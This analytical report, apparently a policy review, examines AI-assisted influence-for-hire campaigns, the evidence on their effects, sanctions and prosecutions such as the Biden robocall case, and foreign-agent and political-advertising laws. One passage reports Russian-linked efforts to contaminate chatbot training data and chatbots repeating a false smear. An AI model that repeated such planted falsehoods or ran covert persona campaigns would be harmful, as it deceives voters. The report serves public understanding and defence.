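Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who also worked on the DC Weekly study, tracked 11 invented stories about Zelenskyy's supposed extravagance. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with them about the results. Each story contained words that people had rarely used alongside Zelenskyy's name, such as "Cartier" or "yacht", so the researchers could measure how the share of X posts about him containing those words changed. On average, a story accounted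 for about 8% of all X conversation about Zelenskyy in the week after it appeared.

The method is clever partly because it needs only counts of posts. X no longer gives researchers cheap access to millions of posts, but commercial monitoring tools can still show how many match a search. The team read a large sample of posts as a check, but a keyword search also finds posts that mock or correct a story, and the total may include posts from fake accounts. The 11 stories were also unusually well documented, and a study like this is less likely to include invented stories that nobody noticed.

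Linvill argues that the campaign tries to change what people talk about and need not change what they think, and that policymakers may then mistake the conversation for public opinion. Good evidence supports the first claim, but counting posts cannot test the second, which is about the campaign's effect on policymakers.

### The case for doubt

Tadepalli gives the sceptics' argument that if every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use an AI model that is more persuasive than professional canvassers, there should be signs of it working outside experiments. He finds none. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also accepts that the models can persuade but expects real influence to be harder to achieve. He distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The experiments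 mostly test arguments, whereas a hired firm also deceives people about who is making the arguments.

Weak distribution is one reason for the gap, and another is that the people a campaign reaches often agree with it already. Linvill describes Storm-1516's influencers placing stories in communities that want to believe them, which helps the stories spread but leaves few people to persuade. *The Last Mile of Russian Interference*, from the French institute IRSEM, reports on fieldwork in Moldova in the summer of 2025, mainly in the autonomous region of Gagauzia. It concludes that the circulation of pro-Russian narratives could not by itself explain why people accepted them. The narratives also succeeded because many people there felt politically, socially and culturally marginalised, whether or not they were.

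Sellers also have reason to boast, as the Social Design Agency did. In the podcast interview with Jurecic and colleagues, Thomas Rid described a feedback loop in which collective fear of influence operations encourages more contractors to enter the business.

The field studies support the middle position DiResta took in October 2026, accepting the gains in production but leaving the effect on public opinion open. Wack and colleagues measured a rise in output precisely, but nobody has measured a change in a real electorate's opinions.

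The absence of visible effects is weaker evidence than Tadepalli suggests. If a campaign moved national opinion by half a point, ordinary polling error would hide the change, and outsiders rarely have the data to look for anything smaller.

### Where small or narrow effects matter

A small effect could decide a close election. If a million people vote and the margin is 5,000, switching 2,500 voters would produce a tie. An operation that reached 100,000 voters would need a net one in 40 of them to switch. The experiments don't rule out an effect of that size, but neither Wack and colleagues nor the Clemson team measured votes. In Moldova, investigators would also have to separate the effect of the messages from that of the bribes to prospective voters that the IRSEM researchers documented.

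Harassment can work without a large audience. If replies like those the pro-Nvidia network aimed at Chris McGuire made a critic stop speaking out, a national survey would not detect the effect. Researchers would have to ask the targets and compare what they published before and after the harassment.

Repetition can also give a false impression of consensus. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* starts from the "illusory truth effect", the well-established finding that people are more inclined to believe a statement they have seen repeatedly. Campaigns have long exploited this by posting the same message from many accounts, as some did to support false claims that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election. A language model can reword the message for each account, so that the posts look like separate opinions. Tests in which people read one article once do not measure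 this effect.

Chatbots may help influence campaigns that struggle to reach people. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video probably made with AI falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee, of misconduct. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the Russia-linked video. She argues that this gives a campaign more credibility than any social media post could.

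Some operators seem to deliberately target chatbots, as the Social Design Agency did with its planned encyclopaedias. Quelle and colleagues describe Pravda, a network of about 150 Russian web domains that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Some researchers think its purpose was to contaminate the data that AI companies use for training. The number of people who received the false answers about Talarico is unknown, and only the companies that run the chatbots could count them.

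### Why experiments do not scale up to campaigns

Most persuasion experiments use forced exposure, in which researchers make sure participants see the message. Campaigns cannot do this. Estimating a campaign's effect on a whole electorate means multiplying the effect on each person reached by the share of people reached and by the share of the effect that lasts.

If a firm held conversations with 1% of a country's voters and was as persuasive as GPT-4o in the British experiment, the initial effect of about ten points would move the national average by about 0.1 points. A month later, about 40% of that effect would remain, or 0.04 points. In a country with 50 million voters, this would take half a million conversations of nine minutes each.

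Even that sum assumes that voters would respond as the participants did, which is doubtful. The participants were paid and had to stay for at least two exchanges, while real users can scroll past, and those who stop to read probably already agree. In a real campaign opponents answer back, and voters may know far more about a candidate than the GPT-3 study's respondents knew about Saudi Arabia and the border wall. People can also change their opinion on an issue without changing their vote. These differences suggest that the experiments overstate what a campaign would achieve, although months of repetition from accounts that a reader has come to trust could have a larger effect than any single article. Because the experimental effects are uncertain and firms' claimed views are unreliable, multiplying the two does not give a reliable estimate of a campaign's effect.

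### The data that would settle more of it

Platforms hold much of the data that researchers lack on whether the campaigns change opinions. For each post from a removed network, researchers would need to know which real users saw it, how often and for how long. They would also need to know how it reached those users, because a post shared by a friend may have more influence than one from a stranger. Takedown reports usually publish follower and like counts, which are poor substitutes for this data.

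To measure a campaign's effect, researchers would need a comparison group of similar users who did not see the posts. The people a campaign reaches differ from everyone else, so researchers who simply compared the two would mistake existing views for the campaign's effect. A platform could solve this by withholding the posts from a random group of users and surveying both groups, but it could hardly justify leaving a known deceptive network running for an experiment. A safer design would use accidental differences in exposure, such as a change in the ranking system that showed the posts to some users but not to others like them. The platform would have to preserve records of who saw the posts when it removed the accounts, and researchers would need matching records from other platforms, since most campaigns use several.

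*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that keeps records of this kind. The simulation runs a campaign among as many as 100,000 AI-controlled users and logs every time one of them sees a post. The researchers then compare the users' beliefs with those in an identical run without the campaign. A post has no effect in the simulation until a user sees it. Changes in belief depend on rules the researchers chose, so the results do not estimate persuasion in real people, but the design shows which records a study of a real campaign would need.

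Even complete viewing records would not show how people voted, because the ballot is secret. In the United States, researchers can often find out from public records whether a person voted. They could therefore test whether a campaign had kept people from voting more reliably than whether it had changed whom they voted for.

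## Sanctions, prosecutions and fines so far

Platforms and governments can act against an influence-for-hire firm without proving that its operation changed anyone's mind. Platforms act on the use of fake accounts, sanctions authorities on a firm's ties to a hostile government, and prosecutors on offences such as displaying a false caller ID or failing to register as a foreign agent. The table shows what followed the exposure of ten firms.

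| Firm | Exposure | Measure | Outcome | Still trading in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archimedes Group (Israel) | Facebook, 2019 | Facebook ban | No government penalty known | Unclear |
| Fazze (Russia) | Influencers and press, 2021 | Facebook takedown | Client never identified | Probably not: a director of a linked company said in 2021 that it was closing |
| Social Design Agency (Russia) | Journalists and researchers, 2022 | EU, US and UK sanctions; US seizure of web domains | New campaigns in 2026 | Yes |
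| Structura (Russia) | Journalists and researchers, 2022 | EU, US and UK sanctions | No further measure known | Unclear |
| Team Jorge (Israel) | Forbidden Stories consortium, 2023 | None known | Tal Hanan denied wrongdoing | Unclear |
| STOIC (Israel) | OpenAI and Meta, 2024 | Bans by both companies | Israeli minister denied reports that his ministry was the client | Unclear |
| Tigerweb (Russia) | Viginum, 2024 | EU sanctions, 2025 | No further measure known | Unclear |
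| GoLaxy (China) | Vanderbilt researchers, 2025 | None known | Removed security work from its website | Yes, on Ohlberg's 2026 account |
| BlackCore (Israel) | Reuters and Viginum, 2026 | Meta takedown that named no firm | Removed its online presence | Unclear |
| IntelEye (Israel) | The New York Times, 2026 | None known | Co-founder denied running influence campaigns | Apparently, in September 2026 |

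No government penalty is publicly known for seven of the ten firms. Facebook sent Archimedes a cease-and-desist letter when it banned the firm, and Meta later did the same to STOIC, but such a letter is only a demand to stop. A ban removes a firm's existing accounts, and new ones are cheap.

A ban also leaves no public record of what the firm did next, which is why many entries in the last column are unclear. A business like BlackCore, which has no legal status as a company, will not appear in a list of dissolved companies. One operator that OpenAI banned in 2024 was probably running accounts with Anthropic's Claude a year later.

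### Sanctions on the Social Design Agency

Governments have done far more against the Social Design Agency (SDA) than against any other influence-for-hire firm. In July 2023, the EU sanctioned it and another company, Structura, using the sanctions it had created over Russia's actions against Ukraine. This came about a year after journalists and researchers exposed Doppelgänger, the SDA's operation using cloned newspaper websites. In March 2024, the US Treasury sanctioned both companies, along with SDA founder Ilya Gambashidze and Structura owner Nikolai Tupikin, under Executive Order 14024, which covers harmful foreign activities of the Russian government. Britain sanctioned the SDA and Gambashidze under its own Russia sanctions in October 2024.

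Also in October 2024, the EU created separate sanctions for what it calls hybrid threats, which include sabotage, cyberattacks and information manipulation. The Record's *EU issues first-ever sanctions over ‘Russian hybrid threats’* reported that the first list, in December 2024, named 16 people and three organisations. Ukrinform's *Brussels agrees first sanctions against those responsible for hybrid attacks on EU* reported that the targets included Doppelgänger. Sofia Zakharova, the presidential official who supervised much of the SDA's work, has been under EU sanctions since December 2024.

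On 16 November 2026 the EU added the SDA and 24 of its employees to the hybrid-threats list. *Russia's FIMI and malicious cyber activities* (Council of the EU, 2026) named them among 30 people and two organisations. *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor* (Martin, 2026) reported that the employees included caricaturists, news monitors, a system administrator and Andrey Perla, whom the EU calls the firm's "chief ideologue". Britain had already sanctioned 22 of the 24. According to a blog post on the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, Ukraine's own register contained only two of the firm's staff, although Ukraine is the SDA's main target.

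An EU listing freezes the listed person's or company's assets in the EU. It also bars EU citizens and companies from giving them money or "economic resources", meaning anything they could use to obtain money, goods or services. Listed people may not enter the EU. American and British listings work in much the same way within their own jurisdictions. These listings cannot stop a Moscow company from taking rubles from the Russian presidential administration, so the restrictions fall mostly on foreign suppliers such as web hosts, domain registrars and advertising platforms. Martin points out that the hybrid-threats rules also let the EU ban transactions involving servers and network equipment, which it has not yet done in the SDA's case.

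On 4 September 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it was seizing 32 internet domains used in the Doppelgänger operation. It argued that the operators had broken money-laundering and trademark laws. The operation had copied newspapers' names and logos, which fit the trademark argument, and neither law required prosecutors to show that the articles were false.

The seizure did not end the campaigns. Weeks later, Alethea found that 70 of 77 X accounts were still active in the related network behind the fake videos that blamed Ukraine. Operators can replace a lost domain with a similar one within minutes, and the cloned news sites that Alethea traced to Doppelgänger in October 2026 used domains registered after the seizure.

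The Insider (2026), a Russian investigative outlet, described the SDA's work in three countries that year. Before Hungary's election in April, Russian networks told voters that a victory for opposition leader Péter Magyar would raise prices and draw the country into war. Before Armenia's election in June, Perla helped coordinate false claims about the prime minister's health and supposed corruption, and the SDA reported to the Kremlin about a website called Yerevan First. In Israel, the firm used invented expert organisations and spread claims that Western weapons sent to Ukraine were reaching Hamas.

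*Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026) uses hacked correspondence to describe the SDA's foreign campaigns. This evidence shows that the SDA kept working for more than three years after the first EU listing, but it cannot show how much more the firm would have done with unrestricted access to Western suppliers.

Sanctioning individual SDA employees may work better than sanctioning the company again. A modestly paid cartoonist who expects to look for another job loses more from a travel ban and a public record than a contractor with a guaranteed client does. Nobody has yet published evidence that the sanctions have made it harder for the SDA to hire.

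### Payments that continued after the listings

Platforms kept selling advertising to sanctioned actors and offering them ways to earn money. Check First, a Finnish research organisation, and its partners traced more than 8,000 political advertisements on Facebook to the SDA. According to heise online's *Meta makes money with Russian disinformation despite sanctions*, Meta earned about $338,000 from them in Europe between August 2023 and October 2024.

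The EU listing covered all of that period, the American listing covered about its last seven months, and the British one came only at the end. Selling advertising to a listed company arguably gives it an economic resource. But EU sanctions rules excuse a supplier that did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, whom it was dealing with, and Doppelgänger's operators hid behind fake accounts. That excuse weakened as researchers and Meta published more of the operation's methods.

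Platforms let approved users earn money through advertising revenue, subscriptions or gifts from followers. *EU-Sanctioned Entities Monetizing on Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X* (2026), by the Dutch non-profit WHAT TO FIX, covered 21 accounts with more than 4.3 million followers between them. The accounts belonged to people the EU had sanctioned over pro-Russian influence work, or to organisations they controlled. Each of the four platforms had given some of the accounts access to these earning tools. Between January and April 2026, only X withdrew that access.

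Platforms do not publish what they pay to individual accounts, so the researchers looked for signs such as a visible subscription button or a place on Facebook's list of partner publishers. These signs show that an account was eligible to earn money, but do not prove that money reached a sanctioned person. Meta and TikTok said they were committed to complying with sanctions but would not discuss the individual findings. YouTube declined to comment and X did not reply.

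Paternoster, Nilsson-Julien and Schumann (2026) reported for Euronews in May that several accounts had since disappeared. Meta's response was slower in other cases. WHAT TO FIX notified the company repeatedly from June 2025, including through the EU Digital Services Act's formal procedure for reporting illegal content. WHAT TO FIX's *Accounts linked to EU-sanctioned pro-Russian influence actors still appear to have access* (2026) found that 4 of the 11 accounts it had flagged to Meta still showed signs of access on 20 July 2026. Meta repeated that it follows sanctions law.

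Meta could face criminal or administrative penalties if regulators decided that the tools were an economic resource. WHAT TO FIX has sent its findings to the authorities in Ireland and France. The accounts in its study belonged to influencers and propagandists, and nothing links them to an influence-for-hire firm. If a platform fails to recognise people who post under their own names, it will have even more trouble recognising contractors who use fake identities.

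### Why Russian firms and not others

The three firms in the table that governments have sanctioned are all Russian. The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, announced sanctions against Tigerweb and its owner, Yevgeny Shevchenko, for spreading pro-Russian content in several Western countries, including France. The five Israeli firms have faced scrutiny from journalists and platforms, but no publicly known sanctions.

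Politics is part of the explanation, since punishing a company in a friendly country strains diplomatic relations. The law matters too, because the EU's hybrid-threats sanctions apply to Russia's destabilising activities and would be hard to use against an Israeli firm working for an African politician. The evidence also differs. The SDA's files and the FBI's affidavit document a state client and campaigns in Europe and America, whereas GoLaxy's files show much more about its products than about their use. China is a rival of the United States, yet no American sanctions on GoLaxy itself are publicly known. Washington has restricted exports to Sugon, one of GoLaxy's investors, since 2019, but it did so because of Sugon's supercomputers.

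Governments can act against private companies in allied countries. In November 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group after finding that foreign governments had used its tools against journalists and activists. No government has taken a comparable step against an Israeli influence firm. As far as the public record shows, Israel has not acted either. Israeli law forbids selling hacking services for foreign political campaigns. Reporters recorded Hanan offering such services, but no charge against him is publicly known.

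### The cloned Biden robocalls

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters answered calls in which a cloned voice of President Joe Biden told them to "save" their vote for November. Investigators obtained emails, text messages and payment records, and could trace the recording from the person who ordered it to the company that put it on the telephone network. This is one of the few cases that show how the law treated each supplier of a piece of synthetic media.

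Steve Kramer, a political consultant who says he has worked on campaigns in 38 states, wrote the script. According to the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, he also chose the number that would appear on voters' screens, which belonged to the household of a former state Democratic chair who was running a campaign for Biden. Kramer told investigators that people are more likely to answer a call from their own state.

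Kramer emailed the script to an acquaintance at 8:57 on a Saturday morning, and the man sent back two audio versions by 10:13. Kramer's father paid him $150 through Venmo. The FCC withheld the man's name, but Engadget's *FCC fines political consultant $6 million for deepfake robocalls* identifies him as Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, who said the recordings took about 20 minutes. He used a voice generator from ElevenLabs. Pindrop, an audio-security company, also identified the tool by analysing the recording.

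Kramer hired Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays recorded messages to lists of telephone numbers. Using equipment from Life Corp., which has the same owners, the company had placed 9,581 calls by 7:12 on Sunday evening. It also added a sentence giving people a number to call to opt out of further messages. Lingo Telecom carried many of the calls onto the public network.

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million, or about $626 per call, for breaking a 2009 law against displaying a false caller ID with intent to defraud or cause harm. The FCC noted that a violation does not depend on what the caller says, although the cloned voice helped to show Kramer's intent. If he had displayed his own number, the agency would have needed another law, such as the one against recorded calls made without consent. It did not confirm that this law covered AI-generated voices until 8 February, 18 days after the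 calls.

New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for the message itself, but in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of 11 charges of voter suppression, each punishable by up to seven years in prison, and 11 of impersonating a candidate (Ramer, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, Associated Press). Kramer admitted ordering the calls. His lawyers argued that the voter-suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll that the national party had not approved. They also argued that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary. These arguments relied on unusual features of this election, so another defendant may not be able to use them.

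The League of Women Voters, which encourages people to vote, and three voters also brought a civil case against Kramer, Voice Broadcasting, Life Corp. and Lingo. All three voters had realised that the voice was fake and had voted. A magistrate judge still found Kramer liable in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), because federal law forbids even unsuccessful attempts to intimidate voters. The judge explained that Kramer's acquittal did not protect him, since a civil plaintiff only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not.

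Such damages awards are small. Each voter was entitled to $500 under federal telephone law and $2,000 under two state laws. The judge recommended tripling this to $7,500 each, or $22,500 for the three voters, because Kramer had acted deliberately. In November 2025 the district court ordered Kramer to pay and banned him from similar conduct nationwide.

The judgment is a weak precedent for two reasons. Kramer never appeared in court, so the judge took the voters' account of the facts as true. American courts also disagree about whether private citizens may sue under the section of the Voting Rights Act the League relied on, and the magistrate judge assumed, without deciding, that they could.

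Kramer refused to pay any of it. In the Associated Press' *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*, he called the lawsuit a publicity stunt and said he had ignored it because a jury had already acquitted him. He had not paid the FCC either.

In *FCC v. AT&T*, decided on 4 June 2026, the Supreme Court clarified how the government would have to collect the fine. The court upheld the FCC's power to issue fines, but only because an unpaid fine creates no enforceable debt until the Justice Department sues and wins, according to Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ’s Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026), a law firm's analysis. In that lawsuit, a jury can consider the facts without deferring to the FCC's findings. One jury has already sided with Kramer, and the department may decide that the case is not worth the expense. No such lawsuit against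 him is publicly known.

The companies that carried the calls settled. The FCC had proposed fining Lingo $2 million for wrongly vouching for the caller ID. American carriers digitally sign calls to show how sure they are that the caller may use the number, and the agency said Lingo had not checked its customer properly. Under the FCC's *Consent Decree* (2024), Lingo agreed in August 2024 to pay $1 million. According to the League of Women Voters, Voice Broadcasting and Life Corp. accepted a court judgment in 2025 and acknowledged that the message could have intimidated voters.

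The FCC took no action against Carpenter or ElevenLabs, and the League did not sue them. Lingo, the carrier, settled for a million dollars although it had no part in writing the message. Kramer, the consultant who planned it, has refused to pay anything. Unlike Kramer, Lingo needs the FCC's cooperation to stay in business. Morgan Lewis similarly notes that companies that deal with the agency regularly often prefer a settlement to a long dispute.

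Neither telephone law would apply to a cloned voice posted on social media, since posting it requires no caller ID or telephone carrier. The case also doesn't show how the law treats clients, because Kramer testified that he acted on his own initiative, to warn people about AI, and no proceeding identified anyone who had hired him for the calls.

### The charges against two RT employees

On the day it announced the domain seizures, the Justice Department charged two employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT over money sent to an American media company. *Right-wing social media influencers were duped* (Suderman and Swenson, 2024) reports that prosecutors accused Kostiantyn Kalashnikov and Elena Afanasyeva of conspiring to launder money and violating the Foreign Agents Registration Act, and that both were at large when the charges were announced.

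Prosecutors alleged that the pair had sent nearly $10 million to a company in Tennessee. The indictment did not name it, but the details matched Tenet Media, which published videos by conservative commentators including Tim Pool, Dave Rubin and Benny Johnson. One commentator's contract provided for $400,000 a month and a $100,000 signing bonus. Prosecutors did not accuse the commentators of wrongdoing and alleged that some had received false information about who was paying. Pool and Johnson said they were victims.

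Tenet posted nearly 2,000 videos, which drew more than 16 million views on YouTube. If the full $10 million went into them, each video cost about $5,000 and every thousand views about $600, several hundred times the list price of fake TikTok views. Tenet's backers were paying for commentators who had their own audiences and whose opinions those audiences would believe were independent.

The charges concerned concealment, alleging a failure to register and the movement of money to support a hidden operation. Prosecutors described the videos as "often consistent" with Russia's interest in deepening American divisions, but publishing such opinions is legal in the United States. If RT had registered and the videos had named their sponsor, as Clock Tower X's websites name Israel, prosecutors would have had no case of this kind. Such a prosecution is therefore easier to defend as consistent with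 free speech, and a firm can avoid one by disclosing its client.

The RT case is unusual because the accused worked for the alleged client. Officials have otherwise rarely named the people who commission influence operations. The EU did so in its November 2026 decision, which stated that the presidential official Sergei Kiriyenko must approve the SDA's major foreign operations. Both clients belonged to a government that was already under heavy sanctions. Neither the client that paid Fazze nor those behind Archimedes have had to answer to any court. The minister denied a report that an Israeli ministry hired STOIC, and no proceeding has tested it.

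### Cuts to American units

The domain seizures and the RT charges relied on American investigators whose units soon lost staff or closed. In a February 2025 memorandum, the new attorney general, Pam Bondi, disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had investigated covert foreign campaigns and shared information with platforms. She also told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the foreign-agent law only for conduct resembling traditional espionage, and moved the unit responsible for registration towards civil enforcement and guidance. Prosecutors might struggle to show that the payments to Tenet Media resembled traditional espionage. Bondi said the changes would free resources and prevent prosecutors from abusing their discretion.

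Other agencies also made cuts. That same month, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps states protect their election systems, placed on leave staff who had worked on election disinformation. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which had publicised Russian and Chinese campaigns abroad, closed in December 2024 after Congress did not renew its authority. In April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio shut the smaller office that had replaced it, accusing that office of censoring Americans. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that she would cut back the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had coordinated intelligence agencies' work on foreign influence, and move its functions elsewhere.

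The cuts affect firms in allied countries as well as Russian ones, because investigators usually need legal powers to get bank records that could identify a client. American agencies still trace foreign campaigns, but the public learned of their work on IntelEye from The New York Times rather than from an official document like the 2024 affidavit on the SDA.

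## Laws that require clients and agents to be named

The American charges against two RT employees included failing to register as foreign agents. Laws can expose hidden clients by requiring agents to register or by requiring messages to carry a label naming the sponsor. The United States, Britain, the European Union and Singapore combine registers, labels and bans in different ways, so an operation that is illegal in one may be legal in another.

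### The Foreign Agents Registration Act

US Congress' *Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938* (1938), or FARA, defines the client broadly. A "foreign principal" may be a foreign government or party, almost any person outside the United States, or a company organised or based abroad, so the term covers private mining companies as well as ministries. An agent is anyone who acts at a principal's order or request, or under its control, and does political, public relations or similar work for it. The definition also covers people who take orders from somebody the principal largely finances, so someone hired through an intermediary can still be an agent. Prosecutors don't have to prove exactly who a principal abroad is.

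An agent has ten days to file a sworn statement covering its contracts, income and spending, and must update it every six months. It must also send the Justice Department copies of material within 48 hours of distributing it, and the material must carry a conspicuous notice that names the principal. Deliberately failing to register carries up to five years in prison, and omitting the notice carries up to six months. The act also bans fees that depend on the success of political work, although a firm could probably still charge by the post or the view.

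Under the US Code (2017), political activities make someone an agent only if they engage in them "within the United States", and the labelling duty covers only people who are in the country. A firm that writes to American readers from an office abroad therefore has no duty to label its posts, and can argue that it need not register either.

FARA exempts lawyers representing a client in court, people engaged only in genuine religious, academic, scientific or artistic work, and news organisations that are at least 80% American-owned and free of foreign direction. The exemption that matters more to companies lets an agent of a private foreign principal avoid FARA by registering as a lobbyist under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, which does not require agents to publish contracts or label material.

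In 2025 the Justice Department decided to reserve criminal charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act for conduct resembling espionage. Saul Ewing's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026), a law firm's annual review, calls the retreat from enforcement the theme of the year. Other conduct is now subject only to civil enforcement, but the act provides for no civil fines. Officials can tell a registrant that its filing is deficient, or ask a court to order someone to register or stop acting as an agent. An agent caught after failing to register might therefore face nothing worse than an order to do so.

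### Foreign money in American elections

A separate federal law bans foreign nationals, including foreign companies, from spending money on American elections at any level. Registering or labelling the message does not make the spending legal. In *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), a federal court ruled that the ban does not cover advocacy about issues, and the Supreme Court affirmed the decision. A foreign company may therefore pay for posts attacking a tax that a senator supports, but not for posts urging people to vote against the senator. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the ban, concluded in 2021 that the ban did not cover state ballot measures.

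### Britain's register and its foreign interference offence

Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme took effect on 1 July 2025. It has a general tier for political influence and a stricter one for particular states, which the Home Office's *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2025) lists as Russia and Iran.

The general tier applies when a foreign power directs somebody to carry out political influence activities in the UK. The Home Office's *Guidance on the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2025) defines a foreign power as a foreign head of state, government, public authority or governing party. Companies, even state-owned ones, and opposition parties do not count. The activity may be lobbying a minister, publishing something to sway an election, or providing money or services for such a purpose. A social media post sent from abroad counts if it clearly targets British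 voters, but a post that makes the foreign direction reasonably clear does not need to be registered.

Whoever made the arrangement with the foreign power must register it within 28 days. Subcontractors have no duty to investigate who is behind their work, but they commit an offence if they carry out an unregistered arrangement, unless they had no way of knowing about the arrangement. The Home Office's *Sector-specific guidance on the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* gives the maximum penalty in this tier as two years in prison.

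The foreign interference offence carries a much heavier maximum sentence of 14 years. *Foreign interference* (2023), part of the National Security Act, makes it a crime to use threats, other criminal acts or misrepresentation on behalf of a foreign power, either intending to affect how people vote or take part in politics or being reckless about that effect. Misrepresentation includes lying about one's identity or purpose, and presenting true information in a misleading way. A fake account that poses as a British voter closely fits this definition. The offence applies to conduct anywhere in the world.

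Proving the connection to a foreign power is harder. Under *Espionage, sabotage and persons acting for foreign powers*, another part of the act, the link may be indirect and run "through one or more companies", but the person must have known about it or had reason to know. In July 2026 Britain also gained the power to designate organisations linked to hostile states. The three initial designations listed in Baker McKenzie's *UK National Security State Threats Act 2026* (2026) include Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps but no influence-for-hire firms.

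### The EU's rules on political advertising

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) defines its scope by the message instead of the client's nationality. It has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Political advertising includes preparing, placing or publishing a message for a politician or party, or a message from anyone else that is "liable and designed" to influence an election, voting behaviour or legislation in the EU.

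A political advertising service is a business that does any of this, normally for pay. A platform that carries a user's post without being paid for it does not provide such a service. The user may still be covered if a third party paid for the post, because the exemption for personal opinions then no longer applies. This brings hired influencers and paid fake accounts within the rules, although most people would not call their posts advertisements.

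Each advertisement must carry a label with the sponsor's name and a link to a transparency notice. The notice identifies the sponsor, whoever ultimately controls it, and whoever paid if that was someone else. It also gives the total amount spent and whether the money was public or private and from inside or outside the EU. Firms without an office in the EU must appoint a legal representative there. National authorities can demand records, inspect premises and impose fines of up to 6% of annual turnover or income. Journalists, approved researchers and election observers can also ask a firm for the information, normally free of charge, and the firm should answer within a month.

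In the three months before a vote, firms may sell services related to it only to sponsors who declare that they are EU citizens, foreign residents entitled to vote in it, or EU companies without foreign owners. Firms must reject declarations that are obviously wrong, but they do not have to check the others.

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertising in the EU before the rules took effect, and Meta followed in July 2025. Google objected that the definition was too broad to apply reliably at scale, and Meta called the requirements unworkable. Their withdrawal removed the main places where an honest sponsor could buy a labelled advertisement. Covert buyers such as the Social Design Agency, which used fake accounts, lost much less. The regulation's public advertising archive will also contain less than legislators expected.

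### Singapore

Singapore's Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act 2021 is much broader. It counts foreign businesses and private individuals as foreign principals alongside governments. Covert or deceptive online activity on behalf of any of them can be a crime if it targets Singapore's politics. The home affairs minister can also order platforms to block accounts or hand over information about them, without first identifying or prosecuting the operator. Political parties, members of parliament and others the authorities designate as politically significant must report donations and foreign affiliations.

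In July 2024 the government used the power to block accounts for the first time, ordering platforms to restrict 95 accounts that it linked to Guo Wengui, an exiled Chinese businessman. The accounts had posted videos claiming that China had chosen Singapore's new prime minister.

The minister can act quickly, but the ordinary courts may examine only whether the minister followed the correct procedure. People who object to an order can appeal to a special tribunal. Press freedom groups have criticised how much the law leaves to the government's judgement.

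### One campaign under four sets of rules

Suppose a private mining company in country C wants voters in country D to reject a party that plans to tax mining. The company hires a PR agency in country B, which pays a firm in country A to run 500 AI personas posing as local voters. No government is involved, and countries A, B and C are all outside the EU.

| Voters in country D | Mining company (C) | PR agency (B) | Firm running the personas (A) |
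|---|---|---|---|
| United States | May not pay for posts urging a vote for or against a candidate; may pay for posts about the tax | Must register only for political work within the US | Can argue that it need not register; no duty to label posts sent from abroad |
| United Kingdom | No duty to register, because it is not a foreign power | No duty to register | No duty to register; no foreign interference offence without a link to a state |
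| An EU country | Must declare that the service is political; may not sponsor it in the last three months before the vote | Must keep records, pass on the client's name and appoint an EU representative | Must label the posts with the client's name and appoint an EU representative |
| Singapore | Counts as a foreign principal | Risks prosecution if it takes part in the covert work | Commits an offence if it knowingly runs a covert political campaign; platforms may have to block the accounts |

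The EU's rules are the only ones that require everyone in the chain to disclose, but they depend heavily on the firm's cooperation. A firm that posts as 500 invented voters is unlikely to label the posts as advertisements or appoint a representative in the EU. If it does neither, the authorities may not learn that it exists. Because the platform carries the posts for free, the regulation does not require it to ask who paid for them.

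If the PR agency were in Brussels, regulators could inspect its offices and demand its invoices, normally within eight working days, or within 48 hours in the last month before the vote. The regulation's duties also apply to whoever provides the service in substance, so a shell company would not necessarily protect the agency. But the client can choose an agency outside the EU, which would do the job equally well.

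In Britain the result depends on who is behind the mining company. If the government of country C had told the company to run the campaign, the company would have to register. The agency and the firm would have to check its registration only if they had information pointing to the government's role. If the company told the agency nothing about the government, neither supplier would commit a registration offence. The foreign interference offence might still apply to the company, but every intermediary makes it harder to prove that the people running the accounts knew who they were working for.

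American law would apply more clearly if the agency paid Americans to post, as SideShift's clients did. Those creators would be working in the United States for an agency paid by a foreign company, so FARA could require them to register and label their videos. But a violation is a crime only if it is deliberate, and a creator whose brief mentions only the cost of living may not know that a mining company is involved.

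Singapore's law does the most against a firm that stays abroad, because the minister can order platforms to act without the firm's help. Somebody still has to find the accounts, and the law does not bring the people who ran them to court. Voters would not learn from its disclosure rules that a mining company had paid.

### Clients and firms that escape

If the client were a party in country D instead of the mining company, the foreign-agent laws, the British offence and Singapore's rules on foreign interference would no longer apply. The EU's regulation would, because it also covers domestic sponsors. In the United States, campaign finance law covers some of this spending but does not require the person posting to disclose it. The Federal Trade Commission requires influencers to disclose payments for advertising products, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that it exempts political messages.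 The Federal Election Commission has never acted on repeated proposals for rules on social media, and the four states that require influencers to disclose political payments do so only for state and local races.

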